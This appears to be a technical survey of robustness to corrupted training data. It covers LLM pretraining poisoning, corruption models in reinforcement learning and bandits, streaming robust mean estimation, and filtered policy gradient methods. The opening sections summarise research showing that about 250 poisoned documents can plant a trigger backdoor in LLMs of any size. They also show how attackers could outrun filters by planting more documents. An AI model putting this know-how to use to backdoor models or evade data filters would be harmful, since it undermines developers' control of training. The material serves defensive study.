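Language models learn from huge amounts of text, mostly from the public web. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that controlling 0.001% of the training data was enough for an adversary to plant a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. If the adversary always needed a fixed share of the data, larger training sets would be harder to attack because the adversary would have to corrupt more text.

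Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training data. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, half of them on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter and the rest on half or double that amount. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents that associated a trigger with gibberish. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Training on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models didn't protect the largest ones.

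For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%. A filter with a guarantee for ε = 1% would allow for over 6,000 times as many corrupted tokens, but the guarantee limits the average error, and this attack barely affects the average. Under the spectral separation condition, outliers that make up 0.00016% of the samples are only guaranteed to be found if they lie at least about 1,900σ from the clean mean.

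A high detection rate may not help much, because the adversary can plant more documents. If a filter catches 90% of them and the rest remain effective, the adversary can get 250 into the training set by planting 2,500, which would still be only about 0.0016% of the data. To judge the filter, a tester therefore needs to know what share of the outliers it removes, how many the attack requires, and how many the adversary could plant.

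The result also held for *fine-tuning*, further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a publicly available model, to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. This took about as many outliers with 100,000 clean samples as with 1,000. More complicated behaviours might require more outliers.

Besides filtering, Souly and colleagues suggest searching the trained model for backdoors. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. How quickly it weakened depended on how the outliers had been mixed into the earlier data. They did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive.

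## Choosing what to filter when the data come from decisions

In reinforcement learning, an analyst has to decide what counts as a sample before filtering the data. A sample could be a single reward, a step, a whole episode or a user who comes back many times. The same attack can corrupt 1% of the samples under one choice and half of them under another.

### Which assumptions fail

The i.i.d. theory requires all clean samples to come from one distribution. A learner that changes its policy also changes which states it visits, so last month's episodes and today's come from different distributions even if nobody has tampered with them.

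Steps within an episode also depend on each other. If users who arrive absorbed stay absorbed for all 50 steps of a visit, the learner gets information about only 200 users from 10,000 steps over 200 visits. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, point out that this dependence makes it hard to apply the standard results of robust statistics directly.

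*Q-learning*, a common way to estimate the Q-function, updates its estimate for a state and action using the observed reward plus its current estimate of the best Q-value in the next state. An error in one state's estimated value therefore spreads to the states that lead to it. In the recommender example, suppose fake records raise the estimated value of an absorbed user from 20 minutes to 60. The estimate for opening with an essay then rises from 3.4 to 0.5 + 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 1 = 7.4 minutes, even though every record of a first recommendation is genuine.

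Such errors can grow over many steps. When a process has no end, learners usually apply a *discount factor* γ below 1, so that a reward k steps ahead counts γ^k times as much as an immediate one. If every reward estimate is 0.1 too high and γ = 0.99, the Q-values settle at 0.1/(1 − γ) = 10 too high. Maity and Mitra (2026) warn that such bias can accumulate until an error bound becomes meaningless.

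The adversary can also react during learning. Strong contamination describes an adversary who edits a finished dataset. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) note in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* that when data arrive over time, this definition doesn't specify who moves first or what the adversary knows at each point.

Part of the i.i.d. assumption usually still holds. According to *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019), standard methods treat the rewards and next states that follow a given state and action as independent draws from fixed distributions. A learner can therefore keep a separate list of rewards for each state and action, and filter each list like an ordinary sample. But the policy determines how long each list gets, and the adversary may be able to concentrate its corruption on one list.

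### Ways of counting corruption

Zhang and colleagues let an adversary corrupt at most a fraction ε of all episodes. The adversary knows the MDP and the learning algorithm. It sees each state, action, reward and next state, and can then replace the reward and next state with anything. Limiting the fraction of episodes suits a chatbot that sometimes talks to a malicious user, because that user controls the whole conversation.

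The limit on the fraction of corrupted episodes applies only to the final total, so with ε = 1% and 10,000 episodes, the adversary could corrupt the first 100, when the learner has no other data. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) rules this out by requiring that, for every t, at most a fraction ε of the first t iterations are corrupt. With ε = 1%, the first 99 iterations are therefore clean.

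A fixed log for offline learning consists of *tuples*, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. If an adversary edits the log after it is collected, ε can be the share of tuples that are corrupted, and the strong-contamination model applies. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023), the adversary instead interferes during collection, so a change at one step affects the rest of the episode. In a 50-step episode, a false first transition could lead to 49 genuine steps in states that the learner would otherwise never have reached, and a count of corrupt tuples would not include those steps.

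Other models give each step a fixed probability of corruption, as in Huber contamination. Maity and Mitra's 2025 model applies this to rewards. Their 2026 model adds a second probability for the next state, and it allows the two kinds of corruption to occur together more often than they would by chance. The adversary in that model falsifies the next state the learner observes, but the process continues from the true one. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) studies an adversary that changes where the process goes but cannot send the learner to a state that would be impossible without corruption.

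A *corruption budget* C limits the total amount of corruption rather than the fraction of data that is corrupted. Some papers count corrupted episodes, while Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, add up the sizes of the changes to rewards and transitions. If an adversary changes one reward by 0.01 in each of 1,000 episodes, C is 1,000 by the first method and 10 by the second. Adding up sizes makes most sense when rewards have a known range, because the learner can clip any reward outside it. Without a known range, a single false reward of a million would add about a million to C.

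A fixed corruption budget C becomes a smaller share of the data as the number of episodes grows. A budget of 100 episodes is 1% of 10,000 episodes but only 0.01% of a million. An adversary who corrupts a constant share ε of T episodes has a budget of εT, which may be too large for regret bounds that depend on C to be useful.

The difficulty also depends on whether the adversary changes rewards or transitions. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that learners can perform almost as well when an adversary chooses new rewards in every round, as long as the transitions stay fixed. The problem becomes much harder when the adversary can change the transitions too.

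### What 1% can mean

Suppose a learner collects 10,000 episodes of 50 steps each, or 500,000 steps, and the clean episodes visit one rare state 100 times in total. The table shows what an adversary can do by corrupting 1% of the data, depending on the unit used to count that 1%.

| What the 1% limits | Corrupt steps | Episodes affected | Corrupt share of the rare state's data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
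| Episodes, chosen by the adversary | up to 5,000 | up to 100 | half, with one fake visit per corrupt episode |
| Steps, chosen by the adversary | up to 5,000 | up to 5,000 | up to 100% |
| Probability of corruption at each step | about 5,000 | about 3,950 | about 1% |

An adversary who can choose which 5,000 of 500,000 steps to corrupt can put one in each of 5,000 episodes. For a filter that treats whole episodes as samples, half the samples are then corrupt (ε = 50%), and even the median breaks down. To keep the share of corrupt episodes at 1%, the adversary would have to be limited to 100 steps, or 0.02% of the total.

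Although 100 episodes are a small share of the total, an adversary that controls them can send them all to the rare state. One fake visit in each adds 100 false samples to the 100 genuine ones. If the adversary can keep the process in that state for all 50 steps of each episode, it adds 5,000 false samples, and 98% of the state's data are bad. An adversary that watches each episode as it unfolds can wait for genuine visits instead of faking them. If the 100 genuine visits fall in different episodes, it can corrupt the reward at every visit, leaving no clean rewards for that state.

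Independent corruption at each step prevents this kind of targeting. On average, one of the 100 genuine visits has a false reward, and the chance of five or more false rewards is about 0.3%. The trimmed mean can then filter the rewards for each state with roughly the same ε as for the whole stream.

When the adversary can choose its targets, the risk grows with the number of lists. If the data cover d state-action pairs equally, an adversary who concentrates all its corruption on one pair can corrupt a fraction dε of that pair's data. This is why the lower bound for fixed datasets depends on the dimension.

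### Before or after the action

A *weak adversary* chooses its corruption before the learner picks an action, and a *strong adversary* chooses it afterwards. A strong adversary may still have a small budget. The difference is easiest to see in a *bandit* problem, an MDP with one state, where the learner picks an action in each round and receives a reward.

Suppose there are 1,000 rounds and the learner picks a certain action with probability 1% in each, or about ten times. The adversary has a budget of 10 and can change a reward by at most 1. A strong adversary can wait until the learner picks the rare action and then change the reward, so it corrupts all ten samples. A weak adversary has to choose its ten rounds in advance, and on average the learner picks the rare action in only 0.1 of them.

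Di and Gu (2026) explain in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* why this is so damaging for algorithms that use *importance weighting*. These algorithms divide each observed reward by the probability of choosing that action, to make up for the rounds in which they didn't try it. Here, the rare action has probability 0.01, so each of its rewards counts 100 times. The strong adversary therefore shifts the sum of the estimates by 10 × 100 = 1,000 over 1,000 rounds, an error of 1 in the average. The weak adversary's expected effect on the sum is 10 × 0.01 × 100 = 10, an error of 0.01 in the average.

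Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, express the same distinction as two measures of corruption. They imagine that in every round the adversary plans in advance how it would corrupt each action. C, which is used in guarantees that cover a strong adversary, adds up the corruption of the actions the learner picks. C∞, which is used in guarantees that cover a weak adversary, adds up the largest planned corruption in each round, whether or not the learner picks that action. If the plan is always to change the rare action's reward by 1, C is about 10 and C∞ is 1,000.

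The learner benefits from a weak adversary only if the adversary can't predict the learner's actions. An adversary who knows a deterministic algorithm and has seen the history can work out the next action and plan a corruption for that action alone, which makes C∞ equal to C. Liu and colleagues prove that deterministic algorithms therefore cannot achieve the better bound for weak adversaries. Their algorithm draws each action at random from a chosen distribution, whereas some similar algorithms only fix how often to take each action, so their actions could be predictable.

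Knowing more doesn't always help an adversary. Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018), in *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, study a learner who looks for the action with the highest median reward when each observation has probability ε of being false. They compare three adversaries:

- An *oblivious* adversary chooses its false rewards in advance.
- A *prescient* adversary knows all the true rewards, past and future, and which observations it will corrupt, but has no influence over which ones these are.
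- A *malicious* adversary can also make corruption more likely for some true rewards than for others, as long as the overall probability remains ε.

The learner needs the same number of samples against an oblivious adversary as against a prescient one, but a malicious adversary can do up to about twice as much harm. With ε = 10%, the first two can push the observed median up to the 56th percentile of the true rewards by adding very high values. A malicious adversary can push it to the 60th by using such values to replace only rewards below the median. It has this advantage because it can choose which clean samples to remove, as in strong contamination of a fixed dataset.

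### New discoveries look like outliers

A learner explores to find rarely seen states and unexpectedly high rewards, which are the data a filter is most likely to remove. Suppose 9,980 of 10,000 episodes earn a reward of 1, and the other 20 reach a new state and earn 100. A trimmed mean that removes 1% from each end discards all 20. Trimming less doesn't solve the problem, because an adversary could have faked the same 20 episodes to lure the learner towards a worthless state.

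Filtering the rewards for each state separately avoids comparing a new state with familiar ones, but leaves few samples for each filter. With a failure probability of 1%, the trimmed mean without a split removes at least six values from each end, so it discards all of the first 12 samples. With the same failure probability and ε = 1%, the version that splits the data needs more than 340 samples before its lower cutoff falls below its upper one.

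Unlike an analyst with a fixed dataset, the learner can return to the new state to check whether the high reward is real. If each step is corrupted independently with probability 1%, 1,000 more visits will be enough to tell. An adversary who chooses its targets would have to fake another 1,000 visits to keep half of the data bad. But if the state is worthless, the learner loses reward on every return visit. If a filter removes the first 20 episodes, the learner may no longer have a reason to go back.

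### Sensors that report in every round

The model by Kane and colleagues isolates one of these difficulties, which is that small errors can add up when an estimate is due in every round. In each of T rounds, each of n sensors reports d numbers, and the analyst then has to estimate the mean of the current readings. The sensors could be users who each rate a series of a company's new features.

The contamination is strong: the adversary may replace the complete records of a share ε of the sensors. The clean sensors are independent of each other, but one sensor's readings may be correlated over time, and the distribution may differ between rounds. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in all rounds.

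If the analyst could wait until the end, this would be the ordinary problem of estimating a mean. Each sensor's readings would form one long vector, and the spectral filter would give a total error of order r, the stability parameter of the clean data, regardless of the number of rounds. Waiting helps only when there are outliers, because the filter has to use all the coordinates together. Without outliers, averaging each round's readings as they arrive gives the same answer as waiting.

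Filtering each round separately can leave an error of order r in each round, so the total can reach r√T. Suppose clean readings come from a standard normal distribution, and 5% of the sensors always report 1. No single round looks wrong, but the mean shifts by 0.05. Over 10,000 rounds, the total error is 0.05 × √10,000 = 5.

It does not help here to carry the weights forward, so that a sensor that looked suspicious in one round counts for less in the next. The variance in each round is about 1, as it would be for clean data, so the filter never lowers any weights. Kane and colleagues describe a more careful attack, in which the readings in each round look exactly like clean normal data with a slightly different mean. A filter that examines one round at a time would then have no basis for lowering any sensor's weight.

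Their algorithm carries forward the readings as well as the weights:

1. Give all sensors equal weight before the first round.
2. In each round, add the new readings to the end of each sensor's record.
3. Run the spectral filter on the complete records, lowering the weights of suspect sensors instead of deleting them.
4. Return the weighted mean of the newest readings, and keep the weights for the next round.

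In this example, the false records gradually become diagonal outliers like those in the 400-dimensional example. After t rounds, the variance along the diagonal is 0.95 + 0.0475t. It first exceeds the stopping threshold of 9 in round 170, when the filter removes all the false sensors. Ignoring sampling error, the total error stays at about 0.05 × √169 = 0.65, however many rounds follow.

### Where the factor of log T comes from

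Kane and colleagues prove that the total error is at most of order r log T. For clean data with variance at most 1 in every direction, this bound is of order √ε log T. When T is 10,000 rounds, log T is about 9, while √T is 100.

The extra factor arises because the analyst cannot correct old estimates. If the analyst could recompute every estimate with the final weights, the total error would be of order r. The proof therefore has to bound the difference between the estimates the algorithm returned and the recomputed ones.

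Suppose the filter removes a share η of the total weight between two rounds. The records up to the earlier round have low variance both before and after the removal. The removal therefore shifts their mean by at most order r√(η/ε), since a larger shift would have required a higher variance before the removal. Over all rounds, the filter removes a share of order ε, because it takes at least as much weight from the outliers as from the clean sensors.

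The proof replaces each round's weights with the final weights in stages. It groups the rounds into pairs, then into blocks of four, eight and so on, each time replacing the weights with those from the end of the larger block. At each stage, the shares removed in the different blocks add up to at most order ε, so the combined shift is at most of order r. Reaching the final weights takes about log₂ T stages, or 14 for 10,000 rounds, which gives the bound of r log T.

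A better proof would have to use more than the fact that the filter removes only outliers and leaves records with bounded variance. Kane and colleagues construct data for which both hold in every round, yet the total error is of order ε log T. The outliers form T small groups. Each group's readings peak in a different round, and the filter removes the group just after its peak. In a typical round, the group at its peak and the groups due to peak after it contribute errors in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and this sum grows like log T.

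A slower method removes the factor when readings are independent from one round to the next. In the simplest case, where each reading is 0 or 1, the algorithm groups the sensors by their complete histories, averages the new readings in each group, and takes the median of these averages, weighted by group size. To distort the median, the outliers have to behave differently from the clean sensors in many groups. This divides them unevenly when the groups next split, so they end up concentrated in a few groups with little influence on the median. But the number of groups doubles every round, so 50 rounds would require more than 10^15 sensors. Whether an efficient algorithm can avoid the dependence on T is still an open question, even for normal data with known covariance.

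### Learning whom to trust

This method depends on the same sensors reporting repeatedly. If the 5% of false readings came from new accounts in every round, each of those accounts would have only one ordinary-looking number on record, so no evidence would accumulate against any of them. The error would keep growing as 0.05√T.

Some learning systems do have returning sources. In *federated learning*, many devices help train a shared model by repeatedly sending updates to a central server. Kane and colleagues observe that defences usually filter each round's updates separately, which lets malicious devices push the model slightly in the same direction every time. However, each round's updates depend on the model the server last sent out, and therefore on the server's earlier estimates. The theorem doesn't cover this, because it assumes that the clean readings don't depend on the analyst's estimates.

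Even if a reinforcement learner never sees the same user twice, the steps of one episode come from the same source. If the adversary controls whole episodes, it makes sense to treat each episode as one sample, because 50 slightly wrong steps can together reveal a bad episode. If corruption strikes each step independently, a bad step is no evidence about the rest of its episode. Discarding a whole 50-step episode would then waste up to 49 good steps, so it is better to filter the rewards separately for each state and action.

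## Filtering episodes collected by the current policy

Zhang and colleagues applied SEVER to reinforcement learning by turning each episode into one regression sample. Their method, *filtered policy gradient* (FPG), changes one step of the older *natural policy gradient* (NPG) algorithm. ε is again the share of episodes whose rewards and transitions an adversary may corrupt.

### One regression sample per episode

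NPG alternates between estimating the Q-function of its current policy and shifting the policy towards actions with high estimates. Zhang and colleagues assume that every policy's Q-function is linear, so that Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a). The vector φ(s, a) contains d known *features* of the state s and action a, and only the weights w depend on the policy. If an MDP has few states, the analyst can satisfy this assumption by using one feature per state-action pair.

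Each iteration has four steps:

1. Run M episodes with the current policy, and take from each one a state-action pair and an estimate of its Q-value.
2. Fit w to these M samples by least squares, allowing only weights of length at most W.
3. In every state, multiply the probability of each action by e^(η × estimated Q-value), where η is a step size, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
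4. Discard the samples and start again with the new policy.

Suppose the recommender shows headlines and essays equally often to new arrivals, and it estimates a Q-value of 2 for headlines and 3.4 for essays. With η = 0.5, the probability of showing an essay rises from 50% to 67%.

To get a sample from an episode, the learner follows its policy and stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. The state and action at which it stops are the sample's inputs. It then continues, again stopping with probability 1 − γ after each step, and adds up the rewards. A reward k steps ahead enters this sum with probability γ^k, so the sum equals the discounted Q-value on average. The estimate is noisy, since with γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at every step, the true Q-value is 100 and the standard deviation of the estimate is also about 100.

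Because all M episodes in an iteration use the same policy and start in the same way, the clean samples are independent draws from one distribution. Steps within an episode depend on each other, but each episode supplies only one sample. An adversary who controls an episode can make it return any state-action pair and a false Q-value, so corrupting 1% of the episodes corrupts 1% of the regression samples. This regression problem is close to the one that SEVER solves.

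Each regression only has to estimate the Q-function of the current policy. The setting is still not quite i.i.d., because corruption in one iteration affects the next policy and therefore the distribution of the next episodes. The algorithm discards old samples, so an adversary who corrupts the first 100 episodes can affect later regressions only through their effect on the policy.

### A limit for every algorithm

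Zhang and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is an MDP in which, with probability at least 1/4, the algorithm fails to find a policy within ε/(2(1 − γ)) of the best one, however many episodes it collects.

The proof uses two MDPs that differ in one probability. In both, the learner chooses between two actions at the start and ends up either in a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every step, or in a bad state, which gives no reward. The second action leads to the good state half of the time. The first leads there with probability (1 − ε)/2 in one MDP and (1 + ε)/2 in the other. The best action therefore differs between them, and the wrong choice lowers the chance of reaching the good state by ε/2. Since the good state is worth 1/(1 − γ), the loss is ε/(2(1 − γ)).

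The adversary makes the first MDP look like the second by turning some bad outcomes of the first action into good ones. If ε = 1% and the learner takes this action in all of 10,000 episodes, about 4,950 of them reach the good state, and the adversary fakes about 100 more. The number of fakes it needs varies by chance, but provably stays within its budget at least half of the time. When it does, the learner cannot tell the two MDPs apart, and in at least one of them it chooses wrongly with probability at least 1/2. The overall probability of a wrong choice in that MDP is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

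With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the unavoidable loss is 0.5, while the best possible total reward is 100.

### From regression error to lost reward

After T iterations, the algorithm returns a mixture of its T policies: it picks one at random and follows it. The expected gap between this mixture and the best policy is the average gap over all iterations. A lemma that Even-Dar and colleagues first proved for a related algorithm bounds this average by

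(W/(1 − γ)) × √(2 log A/T) + the average over t of √(4Aκe_t/(1 − γ)³).

Here A is the number of actions, e_t is the mean squared error of the estimated Q-values in iteration t, and κ measures how well the starting states cover those that the best policy visits. The first term is the reward lost because learning is gradual, and it shrinks as T grows. Corruption affects the lost reward through e_t, and because e_t is a squared error, the lost reward grows with its square root.

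If the adversary's rewards must lie between 0 and 1, as the clean rewards do on average, ordinary least squares limits the damage without a filter. The false Q-value from an episode cannot exceed the number of steps in it, and the learner decides when to stop. For example, with γ = 0.99, there is a 99% probability that 10,000 episodes all stop within H = 1,375 steps.

The features have length at most 1, so no sample's gradient is longer than 2(W + H). If the adversary replaces a share ε_t of the samples in iteration t, the average gradient moves by at most 4(W + H)ε_t. Least squares brings the corrupted average gradient to zero, or as close to zero as the limit on the weights allows, so the clean gradient must be small too. Because the squared loss is convex, e_t is at most of order W(W + H)ε_t, plus sampling error. The square root of e_t is of order √ε_t, and the resulting gap is of order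 √ε. Zhang and colleagues call this the natural robustness of NPG.

If the adversary can report arbitrarily large rewards, one episode can ruin the least-squares fit, so FPG replaces ordinary least squares with SEVER in step 2. SEVER's bound on the excess loss is of order √ε_t, and taking the square root again gives a gap of order ε^(1/4).

The two results differ for the same reason that the bounds range × ε and σ√ε differ for single numbers. So an analyst who knows the range of the rewards can clip them to that range and use ordinary NPG, which has the better dependence on ε.

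For losses that curve upwards in every direction, SEVER has a smaller bound, εσ²/ξ, which would bring the gap back to order √ε. But when the vector of d features has length at most 1, the curvature ξ cannot exceed about 1/d, so the bound would grow with the number of features.

Zhang and colleagues also had to strengthen SEVER's guarantee, which originally held with probability 9/10. NPG may run thousands of regressions, and hundreds could fail at that rate. They bound the expected error instead. With probability at least 1 − p, the error is at most of order √(ε/p), for any p down to √ε. In the remaining cases the filter may delete too much, but the limit on the weights keeps e_t below 4W². Averaging over all cases gives an expected error of at most order √ε. Their version also lets the label noise depend on the inputs, since some states have much more variable futures than others.

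### Spending the budget on a few iterations

The limit on the adversary applies to all iterations combined, so the adversary can corrupt far more than a fraction ε of the episodes in some iterations. SEVER's guarantee holds only while ε_t, the corrupted fraction in iteration t, is below a breakdown point c, a small constant whose value the theorem does not specify.

If training runs for T = 100 iterations of 100 episodes each and ε = 1%, the adversary can corrupt 100 episodes. If the breakdown point c is 5%, the adversary can exceed it in 16 iterations by putting six corrupt episodes into each. In general, the adversary can exceed the breakdown point in at most εT/c iterations, which is 20 here.

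The filter may return any weights of length up to W in those iterations, including weights that rank the actions backwards. The theorem's step size, √(2 log A/(W²T)), limits how much one such iteration can change the policy. With two actions and 100 iterations, the worst possible weights can raise an action's probability from 50% to about 56% in one iteration. The other 84 iterations use new episodes, and SEVER's guarantee covers them.

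In the proof, the overwhelmed iterations add a term proportional to ε/c to the average gap. This term is of smaller order than ε^(1/4) when ε is small. The bound is largest when the adversary spreads its corrupted episodes evenly, because the average of ε_t^(1/4) is highest when every ε_t is the same. With 1% of episodes corrupted in every iteration, that average is 0.32. If the adversary instead corrupts 1% of the iterations completely and leaves the rest alone, the average is 0.01. When ε is above c, however, the adversary can overwhelm SEVER in every iteration.

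This argument gives a guarantee for the mixture of all T policies. The theorem gives no separate bound for the last policy, the one people usually keep.

### What the bounds assume

Both results require every policy's Q-function to be linear and the set of actions to be finite and small. Neither algorithm needs the value of ε. Clean rewards may be random and unbounded, as long as their means lie between 0 and 1 and their variance is at most σ².

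The learner also needs a *reset distribution*, a set of starting states and actions from which it can begin episodes at any time, and this must cover the features that the best policy encounters. κ is the largest ratio, over all directions in feature space, of the average squared feature value in the best policy's states (with actions chosen uniformly) to the same average under the reset distribution. Suppose there is one feature per state-action pair, and the best policy spends 10% of its time in a state that the reset distribution picks only 0.1% of the time. Then κ is at least 100, and the bounds are at least ten times as large as with κ = 1. κ accounts for the possibility that an adversary aims all its false samples at that state, causing an error there that barely affects the overall average.

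The reset distribution removes much of the difficulty that sets reinforcement learning apart from regression. Even if the adversary has badly misled the learner about a rare state, new episodes keep starting there and supply clean samples. A simulator can start episodes in chosen states, but a website can't start a visit with a user who is already absorbed in an essay.

The powers of ε look reasonable: at ε = 0.01, √ε is 0.1 and ε^(1/4) is 0.32. The constants are much less favourable. For an MDP with one feature per state-action pair and rewards in a known range, Zhang and colleagues bound the gap by order

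√(Aκε/(1 − γ)⁵).

With two actions, κ = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the upper bound on the loss is about 45, although no policy can lose more than 10. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.05%. With γ = 0.99, ε has to be below one episode in two million. In the first case the lower bound is 0.05, so there is a wide gap between the two bounds.

The number of episodes required is also impractical. It grows as 1/α⁶, where α is the part of the gap that the analyst will accept from causes other than corruption. For two actions, γ = 0.9, W = 10, κ = 1 and α = 1, the formulas in the proof for ordinary NPG require more than 10^21 episodes. The theorems do establish that a constant share of corrupt episodes need not make learning impossible. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier methods for corrupt transitions could tolerate only a share that shrinks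 to zero as learning goes on.

### When the learner has to explore

Without a good reset distribution, the learner has to find the important states itself. Zhang and colleagues adapt *policy cover-policy gradient* (PC-PG), an algorithm by Agarwal and colleagues. PC-PG keeps all its past policies as a "cover" and adds a reward bonus wherever the features point in a direction those policies have rarely visited. In each round, it runs NPG with these bonuses and adds the resulting policy to the cover.

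An adversary can now corrupt the learner's record of what it has explored as well as the Q-values. Because the features have bounded length, an ε share of false samples changes the estimated covariance of the visited features by at most 2ε in any direction. The learner can tolerate this in most rounds, but an adversary that concentrates its corrupted episodes in some rounds can spoil those rounds.

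The algorithm needs about d/α³ rounds to reach an accuracy of α. The proof's allowance for corrupted rounds grows with ε times the square of that number, or d²ε/α⁶. A smaller α makes learning more precise but requires more rounds, which gives the adversary more opportunities to corrupt them. Setting α = ε^(1/7) balances the two effects and gives a total gap of order d²ε^(1/7). The analyst has to know ε to choose this α, and the proof assumes that false rewards are bounded.

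The table compares the results, leaving out all constants except d. The last column shows how many times smaller ε has to be to halve the bound.

| Setting | Order of the gap | At ε = 0.01 | Reduction in ε that halves it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | ε | 0.01 | 2 times |
| NPG, bounded false rewards | √ε | 0.1 | 4 times |
| FPG, unlimited false rewards | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 16 times |
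| PC-PG, bounded false rewards, no reset distribution | d²ε^(1/7) | 0.52d² | 128 times |

With only ten features, the last bound is 52 at ε = 0.01. The factor d² arises because the algorithm is designed to cover every direction in feature space. Some direction then gets at most about 1/d of the total coverage, so κ is at least of order d. An algorithm that gradually concentrated on the states of the best policy might avoid this. Zhang and colleagues leave its design as an open problem.

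### Tests on simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues ran experiments on six MuJoCo tasks, in which a program learns to control a body in a physics simulator. The actions are continuous and the policies are neural networks, so the theorems don't apply. They added a filter to *trust region policy optimisation* (TRPO), a relative of NPG that limits how far each update can move the policy.

This version of FPG differs from the theoretical one in several ways. It treats every time step as a sample, which gives far more data, although steps in the same episode depend on each other. It runs four rounds of filtering per iteration and always removes the highest-scoring steps, 2ε of the total, so it needs an estimate of ε. The remaining steps also train a second network, the *critic*, whose estimates of each state's value make the policy updates less noisy.

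In 1% of the episodes, the adversary reversed the sign of the rewards and multiplied them by a factor δ. Zhang and colleagues tried seven values of δ from 1 to 64 and used the most harmful one against each algorithm. They repeated every run with three random seeds.

Plain TRPO learned well without an attack but failed completely in all six tasks under an attack with δ = 64. FPG, the filtered version, performed about as well as unattacked TRPO, with or without the attack. In a separate demonstration with δ = 100, Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running figure, learned to run backwards with TRPO and forwards with FPG.

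If 1% of the rewards are reversed and multiplied by δ, the average reward signal is 0.99 − 0.01δ times its normal size. At δ = 64 this factor is still positive (0.35), but the average squared reward is about 42 times its normal size, so TRPO probably failed there mostly because of noise. The average turns negative only above δ = 99, which fits the backwards running at δ = 100.

On Humanoid, the hardest task, TRPO withstood the attack by itself when δ was 1, 2 or 4, as the theorem for bounded rewards would suggest. FPG withstood it at every value tested. FPG's filter removed a larger share of the corrupted data as δ increased, so the most damaging attacks were the easiest to detect. Zhang and colleagues give these detection rates only as curves.

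These results are encouraging, but they cover one simple family of attacks with a single adjustable number. The adversary never changed a transition, although the theory allows it, and never shaped its rewards to get past the filter. The attacks that defeated data sanitisation were designed to get past the filters. Zhang and colleagues describe designing an optimal attack on deep reinforcement learning as an unsolved problem, so their tests can't rule out a much more damaging attack.

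Clipping each reward to its normal range is a simpler defence that might also have worked. It would have reduced an attack with δ = 64 to something much closer to δ = 1, which did TRPO little harm on Humanoid. The experiments did not test clipping, so they don't show how much of the benefit requires a spectral filter.

The fixed removal quota could leave false steps in the data when corruption is uneven. Each iteration used 25,000 time steps. If episodes last 1,000 steps, an iteration contains 25 episodes, and one corrupt episode makes up 4% of the data. A filter set for ε = 1% removes only 2%, so at least half of the false steps remain.

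### Policy gradients since 2021

Zhang and colleagues asked whether anyone could close the gap between ε^(1/4) and ε. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes its result as a partial answer. For MDPs whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, it gives a learner whose average loss due to corruption is of order ε, without a reset distribution. But the algorithm is computationally inefficient, the corruption must be bounded, and the adversary must choose it from the history of earlier rounds. No later bound appears to improve on ε^(1/4) in FPG's own setting, where false rewards are unlimited and the adversary reacts within the episode.

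*Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2021) also filters policy gradients, but its unit of corruption is the agent. Many agents each send a gradient to a server, and some may send arbitrary vectors. The server removes outliers and averages the remaining gradients. With high probability, any false gradient that passes the filter lies within 3σ of the true one, where σ bounds the variation among honest agents. This protects against bad agents, but if every agent meets a few malicious users, all the gradients are partly corrupted and the server has no honest group to compare them with.

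Zhang and colleagues also asked whether the same approach would work for *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a widely used successor to TRPO that clips its updates. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) found that PPO's gradients have heavy tails even without an adversary, and that the tails get heavier as training proceeds. To stabilise ordinary training, it replaces the average gradient with a version of the median of means for vectors. Heavy tails also make filtering harder, because outliers are more difficult to distinguish from extreme clean samples.

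Developers of language models routinely discard samples during reinforcement learning, though for other reasons. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) lists methods that select prompts by difficulty, drop prompts that produce no gradient, or keep pairs of answers with a large difference in reward. Most of these methods address unreliable reward scores or wasted computation. *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (2024) describes a filter that keeps responses for which the reward model is more reliable. Partway through training, one filtering strategy raised the paper's measure of reliability from 0.907 to 0.956, while another lowered it to 0.389.

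*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) corrects the rewards instead of filtering them. The method assumes that each right-or-wrong reward flips at random, and it estimates how often. If 10% of rewards flip in each direction, for example, a true success rate r appears as 0.1 + 0.8r, from which r is easy to recover. The correction improved accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics tasks and 1.5 on programming tasks. An adversary who chose which rewards to flip would violate the assumption that flips are random.

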